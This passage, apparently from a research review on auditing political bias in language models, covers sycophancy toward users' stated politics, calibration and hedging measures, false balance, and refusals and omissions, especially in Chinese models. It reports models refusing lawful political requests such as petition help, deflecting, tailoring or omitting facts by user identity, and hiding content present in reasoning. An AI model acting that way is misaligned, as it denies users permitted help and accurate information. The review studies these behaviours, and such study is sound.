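|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction had 8.0 times the effect of the progressive one on the researchers' main measure, which uses the distance between the model's answers and each party's. The direction of this result is reliable because all six models show it, but the ratio is unstable because the progressive effect is close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive introduction moved the models no closer to Democrats. The shares in the table suggest that the conservative effect is closer to three times as large.

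Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the asymmetry arises because the models already assume a liberal is asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time with no introduction, 87 per cent after the progressive's introduction and 19 per cent after the conservative's. When asked to describe the person, the models nearly always said a researcher, a pollster or an academic. If they are right, part of the left lean in political audits is deference to the presumed auditor. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) fits this explanation. ChatGPT's answers to unrelated questions changed when its memory and custom instructions contained partisan statements. When it had no information about the user, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning people.

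The evidence for deference is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The models rated the presumed auditor's politics at 3.9 on average, near the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Replacing the auditor with a retiree who had received the survey by post moved the answers by only 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the usual left lean were mostly deference to a liberal academic, the retiree should have made more difference. A model that picks the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants may be picking the answer it would give anyway.

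The introduction is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can sound like a request for a conservative Republican's view, and a model that gives one is following an instruction. The researchers accept that this probably explains some of the effect.

These are mostly questions of opinion, so a model that switches from the Democratic to the Republican answer has not made a factual error. But models recognised the survey mainly by its multiple-choice format, and most tests of factual accuracy use the same format and give no information about the user. A model's score on such a test may therefore not reflect its accuracy in a long conversation with someone whose politics are obvious.

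### A stated opinion and a political label

Users can signal their politics by stating an identity ("I'm a conservative") or an opinion ("these regulations are killing our town"). Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items on policy, each containing evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment on them. The prompt included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, rated each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

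Models that responded most to the user's political group tended to respond least to the user's stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's replies differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing groups, but moved 5.2 points the other way when a user expressed an opinion. Llama 3.3 70B moved by 4.6 points for the group and 10.3 for the opinion. Testing only one cue can therefore miss or understate a model's weakness. When both cues were present, the shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts.

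The separation is imperfect. The group descriptions came from Pew's typology of American voters and included each group's political profile, so the model could also infer something about the user's views from a "label". The model was also asked for an opinion and told that it was writing for this particular user, which invites some tailoring.

Most of the study measures stance, but one result comes close to measuring accuracy. The rating models also recorded whether each reply left out one side's facts or arguments. This happened in 9 per cent of replies when the model had no information about the user, 20 per cent when it had the user's group, 28 per cent when it had the user's opinion, and 39 per cent when it had both. In one news item, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22 per cent and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12 per cent after stricter air quality rules.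 If a model mentioned only the costs to a conservative and only the investment to a progressive, neither reply would contain anything false, so a test that checked each number against an answer key would give both full marks.

The figures are approximate because replies were limited to 200 words and the category covers missing arguments as well as missing facts. They still suggest that a factual test should check for missing relevant facts as well as false claims.

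### Do models reason like partisans?

People often judge evidence by whether it suits their side, as in Kahan's gun-ban experiment. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* tested whether models do the same by repeating four earlier studies on ten models. Those studies had 8,558 human participants in total and covered topics including an energy law, fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts. The original researchers varied factors such as which party endorsed a policy, how divided the parties were, and whether participants would have to justify their party loyalty or their reasoning. In the energy study, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty agreed with their party more.

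The models did not follow the human pattern. Correlations between their support for the policies and that of the human participants ranged from −0.26 to 0.53 across models and studies, and most were weak. This is less surprising than it sounds, because in the main experiment the models had no party. A cue that reminds people of their loyalties has little to work on if there is no loyalty to remind them of. (In an additional test on one of the four studies, some models received demographic profiles and still did not match the human results.)

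Cues also affected when the models declined to answer. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be compared in all four studies. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku often declined when asked to justify a party loyalty, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most when given no such motive. In the study of drilling and immigration, six models declined more often when they had received no arguments about the policy, which seems reasonable.

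None of this measures factual accuracy, because the models rated how much they supported a policy and how strong they found the arguments, and neither rating has a correct answer. A model that doesn't behave like a human partisan could still give different facts to different users. The refusals do matter for factual tests, because if a cue about the user changes which questions a model answers, its accuracy on the questions it answers will not be comparable across kinds of users.

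### A settled fact and a sceptical user

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on facts. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six current or recent systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a view through small talk, asked a question on the same topic, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics included abortion, which has no agreed answer, and climate change. For climate change, Timoneda set the target answer in advance at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, meaning that warming is human-caused and serious.

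On climate change, five of the six systems kept the same position for every user, including strong sceptics. Grok 4.3 did not, and it conceded most to sceptics. On abortion, the systems differed widely. GPT-5.5 shifted towards the user's view, Gemma 4 refused to take a position for anyone, and Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. All six agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza.

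GPT-5.5 is the most informative case because it adapted to users on abortion but not on climate change. A model can change its opinions to suit the user without changing the facts it states, so the large shifts found in studies of stance are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses when it knows the user's politics.

But climate change is an easy case. It may be the most thoroughly documented contested fact, and developers have good reason to check that their models get it right. The target is also partly a judgment, because it includes the word "serious". Models may be less consistent about facts they have learned less well, such as the measured effect of one state's gun law. In AssertBench, o3-mini became much less accurate about ordinary facts from Wikipedia when the user denied them, even without any mention of politics.

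## Confidence and hedging

A language model's answer about gun control can be factually correct and still mislead someone by expressing too much or too little confidence. Researchers therefore also need to measure the model's confidence in each answer.

### Calibration in numbers

A well-calibrated model is right about 90 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident, and about 60 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent confident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

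**ECE** = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It uses the confidence p_i in each answer, and y_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

**Brier score** = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. The table applies them to three invented sets of 100 answers.

| | Confidence | Right | Confidence − accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
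|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 90% | 88 | +2 points | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| Charged questions, first model | 90% | 75 | +15 points | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| Charged questions, second model | 60% | 85 | −25 points | 0.25 | 0.190 |

On the charged questions, the first model is overconfident, so its users will believe too many false answers, while the second is underconfident, so its users will doubt answers that are mostly right. ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy and therefore cannot tell these failures apart, which is why *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses confidence minus accuracy. But overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in that figure. If one model had produced both charged sets, its average confidence would be 75 per cent and its accuracy 80 per cent, which looks like mild underconfidence. A method in *V-ECE* (2026)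 avoids both problems by splitting the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which here would contribute 0.075 and 0.125 to the total of 0.20.

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises wrong answers as well as poor calibration, so a model can score better than another despite being worse calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 75 per cent of the time, and always 75 per cent confident, scores 0.188. A less well calibrated model that is right 88 per cent of the time can score 0.106. A worse Brier score on contested topics may therefore mean only that the model makes more mistakes there.

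AUROC measures whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which neither the ECE nor the Brier score shows directly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence scores would give 0.5. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), AI agents gave 23,391 candidate answers with an average confidence of 79 per cent, but only 52 per cent were right. Their confidence was far too high overall, with an ECE of 0.278 and a Brier score of 0.302, but the AUROC of 0.72 shows that it still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

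Two problems from earlier sections get worse when measuring confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, so contested questions that are merely harder will produce overconfidence even if their political content has no effect. Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because its confident right answers are marked wrong. One key in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and so marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong.

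### Token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest comparison of ways to measure a model's confidence, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They gave 80 models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering subjects from physics to law, and measured confidence in three ways.

Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model gave to each fragment of text it wrote. Tao and colleagues took their geometric mean:

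**Token confidence** = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

This requires no cooperation from the model, but it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that is sure that jobs were lost may still hesitate between "employment fell" and "employment declined". Some companies also withhold these probabilities. (In the study of news articles, uncertainty of this kind was higher in unsupported sentences.)

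The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. For the third method, they told the models to hedge if they were unsure, and a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, read each answer and converted its wording to a number. The calibration errors for five of the models were:

| ECE | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
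| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.162 |
| Grok 3 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.334 |

Averaged over all the models, hedging words did best, by roughly 10 per cent, but token probabilities had the lowest error for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and all three of their smaller versions in the study. Some of the success of hedging words among small models is an artifact of the scoring, because the judge gave low confidence to answers that ignored the instructions, and those answers were often wrong.

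A fourth method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. For Qwen3 32B, this gave an error of 0.082, compared with 0.149 for token probabilities and more than 0.2 for the other two methods. It takes more compute, but it works on closed models and doesn't depend on how a model words its answers.

### Turning words into probabilities

A researcher can convert "probably" into a number by looking it up in a table of how people read such words, or by asking a model to judge the whole answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions.

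Models interpret most expressions of likelihood much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on 11 of these expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but usually gave slightly higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37 per cent. Even the human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50 per cent.

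Readers can disagree about how much confidence a statement expresses, and a single number hides that disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a statement's confidence as a spread of probabilities that different readers might perceive. It also scores whole statements, because hedges interact with each other and with their context. For example, "I'm fairly sure it's possible" does not mean the average of "fairly sure" and "possible".

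The most serious problem for political questions is that a judge's own beliefs affect how it reads a hedge. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT two short passages to turn into headlines. One said scientists believed it was "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and the other said scientists believed it was "probable" that early vaccination raised the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that the climate scientists "conclude", but that the vaccine study "suggests" a "possible link". In their main experiment, Belem and colleagues asked ten models how confident a named speaker was in a statement. Whether the statement was true affected the models' ratings far more than people's.

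A judge with this habit would give "immigration probably lowers wages" a different confidence score from "immigration probably raises wages" if it treated only one of them as true. A test could then find a political difference in hedging that comes only from the judge's scoring. Tao and colleagues checked their judge, but on everyday statements that nobody could verify, such as a claim that someone's boss owns a blue car, where this bias can hardly show up. A simple precaution would be to replace the claim with a placeholder, so that the judge receives only "it is probable that X".

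Hedging can also distort the accuracy score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that expressions of certainty or doubt affected the verdicts of all five model judges, though stronger models were less affected. If a grader marks down hedged answers and a model hedges more on politically charged questions, the model will score lower on those questions even when its facts are as accurate as they are on other topics.

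### What should a model hedge about?

A model should hedge when its answer could well be wrong or when the evidence is mixed. It may instead hedge because the topic is controversial. These often coincide, so a test needs questions where they come apart:

| | Evidence supports a firm answer | Evidence is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Contested topic | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Did California's $20 wage reduce fast-food employment? |
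| Uncontested topic | Do antibiotics kill viruses? | Do lower interest rates make households save more? |

Justified hedging appears mainly in the right-hand column, and hedging that tracks controversy appears mainly in the top row. The mixed questions need careful scoring because a program that looks for signs of doubt may count a confident, accurate answer as a hedge. For example, "estimates run from about no change to a loss of 3.5 per cent" accurately summarizes the research on the California law, and a model can be very confident in that sentence.

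Unprompted hedging is a poor guide to error even on questions that aren't political. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models answered, they were wrong 39 per cent of the time on the full questions and 52 per cent on the incomplete ones. They hedged 22 per cent of their wrong answers to the full questions and 27 per cent of those to the incomplete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

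The study reports that 75 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge, which is probably an overestimate. The raters counted answers containing "likely" as unhedged, along with plain statements, and the instructions asked for concise answers, which discourages caveats. When Tao and colleagues explicitly asked models to hedge, the AUROCs for hedging were mostly above 0.7. Their questions and models were different, but models seem to have some information about their own reliability that they don't express unless asked.

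Models may also learn to hedge more in some subjects than in others. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model judged claims in journal articles to be weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. A model trained on those articles could hedge more about the minimum wage than about algebra simply because economists hedge more than mathematicians. A fair test would therefore compare a contested economics question with another economics question.

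*Polistemics* tests models on cases where the evidence about a party's position is missing, vague or contradictory. Researchers therefore know in advance how much doubt is warranted and can check whether the model's reply reflects it. Running the same tests with non-political evidence would show whether naming a party makes the model express more doubt.

### False balance

False balance means presenting a settled empirical question as open. It often starts with good intentions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists who are used to giving both sides on matters of opinion and do the same with verifiable facts.

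*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) looked for false balance in 135,000 replies about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small and now old. The users ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. A model judge scored each reply for false balance from 0 to 3, and a program counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or treated the question as two-sided.

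The false-balance scores stayed close to zero, even with sceptical users. On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to strong sceptics as to neutral users. But it asserted the consensus less when correcting vaccine myths for sceptics. Over five rounds of pressure, it also became less firm about basic climate facts, although its corrections of climate myths got stronger.

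This is decent evidence that even small models rarely present the best-known settled questions as open. But every question in the main results was settled, so a model that declared everything settled would have passed. Counting phrases is also crude, since a reply can avoid "scientists disagree" and still give half its length to a discredited theory. A better test would include all four kinds of question in the table above and ask reviewers whether each reply presents the matter as settled or open:

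**Extra false balance** = share of settled contested questions presented as open − share of settled uncontested questions presented as open

The mixed questions would catch the opposite error, where a model presents an open question as settled.

### Does uncertainty follow public disagreement?

An early attempt to relate a model's uncertainty to controversy came from Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*. It tested Delphi, a model that researchers had trained on crowd workers' moral judgments. Rystrøm took questions from ISideWith, a website that matches Americans to political parties, and turned them into statements such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment". Delphi gave a probability to "yes", "no" and "neutral" for each, and Rystrøm used the entropy of those probabilities as the measure of uncertainty. For public disagreement, the measure was:

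**Contention** = 4 × share answering yes × share answering no

The measure of public disagreement equals 1 when the public splits evenly and 0.36 when it splits 90 to 10. Delphi's uncertainty had no detectable relation to this measure (p = 0.37). Most of its answers were confident, whether or not Americans disagreed about the question. However, the uncertainty measure would also count a model as confident if it was certain that a statement was "neutral."

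Rystrøm called Delphi poorly calibrated, but used the word in a different sense. Most of the questions were normative, so they had no correct answers against which to measure its confidence. On empirical questions, a model's confidence should not follow public opinion. If the public split evenly over whether crime had risen last year and the statistics clearly showed that it had fallen, a model that was only 50 per cent confident that it had fallen would be badly underconfident. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, since Delphi was an experimental model and very different from current chatbots.

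### Hedged arguments in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages*, from November 2026, provides the broadest recent evidence on political hedging. The researchers asked 11 models to write for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. Gemini 3 Flash then rated how much each piece hedged, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (so much that the position is hard to make out). Pieces arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher on average than pieces arguing for one. They scored higher for all 11 models, by between 0.11 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.88 (Aya Expanse 32B), and in every language, by between 0.18 and 0.71.

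The hedging scores show that models hedge some requested arguments more than others, but not that they hedge facts too much. A typical prompt asked for a news article about climate change "opposing environmental policies". Such a request has no correct answer, and nobody checked the claims in the articles. The rating scale also counts any opposing argument as hedging, so a model that adds that the planet is warming gets a higher hedging score even though its article is more accurate.

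The pro side supported environmental and gender policies, but also defence operations, security measures and national identity, so "con" does not mean conservative. Few people oppose "medical services" or "urban mobility", and a writer asked to argue against them might reasonably add a caveat. To learn how hedging relates to facts, the researchers would need to ask empirical questions on the same topics and compare the hedging with the strength of the evidence.

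### A matched test of calibration

No published study seems to compare calibration on matched neutral and charged versions of the same questions. Results by subject are a poor substitute. Tao and colleagues found that models' hedging separated right from wrong answers better in maths, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, but they did not include politics in the comparison. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, has a politics category, but nobody seems to have published separate calibration figures for it. Such figures would reveal little about contested facts anyway, because hardly anyone disputes political trivia such as the year in which a minister took office.

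Models can also be overconfident on obscure trivia that isn't controversial. On *MSQA* (2026), a test in the style of SimpleQA with questions from many cultures, most models got only 20 to 50 per cent right even when their stated confidence was above 90 per cent.

A proper test would start with the paired questions and the non-political control described earlier. The researchers would ask each version plainly, to see how much the model hedges of its own accord, and again with a request for a number. They would also repeat each question to see how often the answers agree, ideally within a short period because public chatbots can change from day to day. Refusals would need separate treatment. The main result would be:

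**Extra overconfidence** = (confidence − accuracy, charged) − (confidence − accuracy, neutral)

In the invented example, this is 15 − 2 = 13 points for the first model and −25 − 2 = −27 for the second. If accuracy and confidence fell by similar amounts, the result would be near zero. The model would be less useful on charged questions, but its confidence would match its accuracy about as well as it does on other questions.

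The test would need more than 100 questions of each kind. With 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 13-point result would run from about 2 to 24 points if the two sets were unrelated, and pairing the questions would narrow it only somewhat. Both sets should also be the same size, because chance raises ECE more in smaller samples. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence would still show an ECE of about 2.4 points on average, more than the neutral set's 2 points.

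## Refusals and omissions

Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize after the Chinese government imprisoned him for advocating an end to single-party rule. When researchers asked DeepSeek V2.5 about him, it apologised and replied that it could not answer. Another Chinese model replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Neither reply gives the user the facts, but a test that scores only answered questions would count just the second as an error.

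### Kinds of non-answer

A refusal is text from the model itself, such as a statement that it cannot discuss a topic. When a reply is blocked, a filter around the model returns an error message, a stock sentence or nothing. An omission is an answer that reads normally but leaves out the key fact, such as a biography of Stalin that never mentions mass killing. Users notice refusals and blocks, but they can't notice an omission unless they already know the missing fact.

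Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use the wording of a refusal to infer its source. A filter probably supplied the refusal if the same sentence appears in response to many different questions, whereas the model probably learned to refuse during training if the wording varies. The source matters because a company can change its filter quickly, and people who download a model don't get the filter with it.

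### Caution or avoidance

A model that cannot correctly state when a law took effect should decline to answer, whether the law concerns abortion or fishing. Political avoidance means refusing political questions that the model would have answered correctly.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that helps to separate the two. Its refusal index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means that ranking the questions by either chance gives the same order, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and a negative index means the model tends to refuse the questions it would get right.

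A single run shows only whether the model refused, not how likely it was to refuse. Pan and colleagues therefore use two runs. The model may refuse in the first, and in the second it has to answer the questions it refused. Every question then falls into one of four groups (refused or answered, right or wrong). From the four counts, a statistical model estimates ρ, the correlation between two hidden, normally distributed tendencies, one to refuse and one to be wrong. The last step converts ρ to a rank correlation:

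**Refusal index** = (6 / π) × arcsin(ρ / 2)

Take the invented model from the section on fair tests, which answered 80 of 100 charged questions, got 12 of those wrong and refused the other 20. The second run could turn out in either of these ways:

| | Refused questions it gets wrong | Refused questions it gets right | Refusal index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 15 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Avoidant model | 3 | 17 | 0 |

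The avoidant model's error rate is 15 per cent on both the questions it refused and the questions it answered, so the risk of error does not explain its refusals.

A low index on political questions does not by itself show avoidance, because models get mediocre scores on every subject. Five open models averaged only 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Comparing matched neutral and charged questions would be more useful. A fall from 0.5 on the neutral questions to 0.1 on the charged ones would suggest that the topic itself was driving refusals. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on general factual questions and did not make this comparison.

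The index would help compare models that refuse often with models that refuse rarely. When researchers instructed models to be more or less cautious, refusal rates changed a lot but the index changed little. The index cannot be calculated for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

The clearest examples of refusal by topic come from Chinese models. China's 2023 regulations require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Their 145 questions covered events that China had censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked the models each question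 in 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also generally wrote shorter answers, even with refusals excluded. All these models are now old. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were tested in 2025, and the rest date from 2023.

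Pan and Xu called a reply completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the right answer. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's replies met this definition, compared with 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. These figures appear to be shares of all replies, including refusals. If so, BaiChuan's rate is as low as the GPT models' because it refused 60 per cent of the questions and had fewer answers to get wrong. As a share of answered questions, the rates would be about 21 per cent for BaiChuan, 34 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for ChatGLM. Small differences between models are unreliable because the automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83 per cent of the time.

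Some inaccurate replies disputed the question. One, about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, said that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Others avoided the point. An answer about internet censorship described lawful management of the internet and never mentioned the Great Firewall. Still others contained invented facts, as in the reply about the Japanese scientist. Inventions may result from deliberate suppression or from a bad guess by a model trained on little text about the person.

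Thirty of the 145 questions were on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu chose these topics by judgment, then checked that they were searchable on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. On these questions, refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and American models, and answers were of similar length. If the Chinese models were simply weaker or more likely to refuse in general, the differences should have persisted. Models also refused more in Chinese than in English, which explains part of the pattern, but language mattered less than where the model came from.

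Pan and Xu think companies are restricting answers to comply with the regulations, but they caution that their study is observational and does not establish the cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, which fits their explanation. But it also came from a university, and one model is very little evidence.

Missing knowledge could also explain some of the gap. Topics that are easy to find on Baidu are probably also common in Chinese training text, while decades of censorship have removed much of the writing about topics that are hard to find there. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so missing knowledge and political avoidance both count as refusals. A refusal index for the sensitive and less sensitive questions would have helped here.

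### Facts missing from political biographies

Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, most of them from 2024, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3 per cent of about 156,000 replies were refusals. Several models refused most often when asked about figures from their own country or region. DeepSeek and Qwen did so for Chinese figures, GigaChat and YandexGPT for Russians, and Gemini, with its default safety filters on, for people from the United States and other developed countries. Many other models showed no such pattern, and some refusals were statements that the model did not recognise the person.

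The researchers used agreement between models to decide what a good answer should contain. If at least 80 per cent of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a fact, leaving it out counted as an omission. They looked only at certain facts, such as whether the person had committed or fought against crimes like genocide, or had advanced or harmed human rights. In English, for example, the models agreed on at least one crime for 310 figures from "other developed countries", and GPT-4o left out an agreed crime for 9 per cent of them.

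Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information that other models included. A count of refusals alone would make it look quite open. The finding about omissions is fragile because the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, and short answers leave more out whatever the topic.

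The bigger problem is using agreement among the models to decide which facts a response should include. Most of the 14 models are Western, so an "omission" by a Chinese or Russian model may be a disagreement about what matters in someone's life. If nearly every model leaves out the same fact, this method records no omission. Human experts could list the essential facts about each person in advance, which would be slower but would avoid both problems.

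### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares a model's answer with its own reasoning instead. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its API returns both. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked it, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article. They also asked it to comment on 20 baseline topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

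Twelve of the sensitive topics (1.9 per cent) produced a block or an empty reply. For another 72 (11 per cent), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened with the baseline topics. An audit that counted only blocks and empty replies would have missed the 72 omissions.

The baseline of 20 topics is too small to rule out chance. If its topics had the same 13 per cent rate of blocks and omissions as the sensitive ones, it would still contain no cases about 6 per cent of the time. A finer measure, the share of keywords in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, was significantly lower for sensitive topics. But the two sets also differ in other ways. The sensitive prompts contained the words "in China" and the baseline ones did not, and many of the baseline topics, such as the 9/11 attacks, are among the best-known events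 in the world. Chinese topics that the authorities never censored would have been a better control.

Keywords are also an imperfect test of content. An answer can discuss a protest without using the prompt's word for it, or repeat the word and leave out everything important. A keyword in the reasoning may be copied from the question, so it doesn't show that the model had the facts and suppressed them.

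### Taking out the politics

A researcher can also keep a request but remove its political content. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried this with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on censored tweets and half adapted to several countries from prompts about topics sensitive in China. They replaced each prompt with a neutral question about whether the model could discuss its topics. Refusal rates fell in all seven models, for example from 37 to 7 per cent for GPT-4o and from 39 to 5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 32B.

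The rewriting removed much more than political cues. It turned a hostile demand about a minority into a polite enquiry about a subject, so refusals may have fallen because the prompts lost harmful content, specific detail or politics. Yadav and colleagues also interpret the results inconsistently, first describing a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship and later counting the refusals that remain as the censorship.

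Llama 3.1 8B still had a headline refusal rate of 27 per cent on the rewritten prompts, but that figure excludes irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which made up 87 per cent of the total. Refusals were only about 3 per cent of all its replies, so the headline figure can wrongly suggest heavy censorship.

### The same request in another country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used tighter controls. In their first test, they gave four Chinese and four American models 58 political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, which seems to show that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests.

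Matching the requests on severity makes them more comparable, but the evidence is still weak because the comparison depends on only eight models. Of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, 17 produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most permissive American models, changes the difference from 18.4 points to −0.9. The apparent aversion may therefore result mainly from which American models the researchers picked.

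The researchers' second test used each model as its own control. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement about a policy. Each request had versions about China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

| Requests refused (%) | About China | About a foreign country | About a fictional place |
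|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi K2.6 gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same help for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. The activity was identical, so general caution can't explain the difference. An aversion to named places can't explain it either, because the foreign and fictional versions had similar results. This is strong evidence that these models treat politics in China differently from politics elsewhere. It doesn't show why, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused it. The American models' refusal rate was also 23 points higher when the request concerned China. Some of the caution may arise because organising a petition is riskier for the user in Beijing than in Toronto.

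Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to organise other people and 33 per cent of requests for solo writing or research. They refused 42 per cent of solo tasks that criticised the government. When asked to classify the requests, three of the four models nearly always classified this kind of criticism correctly as not involving organising anyone, so misunderstanding the request is unlikely to explain the refusals.

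When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to about 20. But the models also deflected more, by pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. They did this in 23 per cent of political replies in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. A refusal count based only on the phrase "I cannot" would miss these deflections. Counting them as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese, though it is still smaller than in English.

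All of these were requests for help with a task. A model that won't draft a petition about the minimum wage in Guangzhou might still state that wage correctly.

### Newer models

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) provides results for models from July 2026. Its main test measures whether models will help spread state propaganda, but two control experiments are more relevant here. The researchers asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The table shows how often a model wrote a post that kept the claim at full strength or exaggerated it.

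| Posts keeping the claim (%) | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 | 55 |
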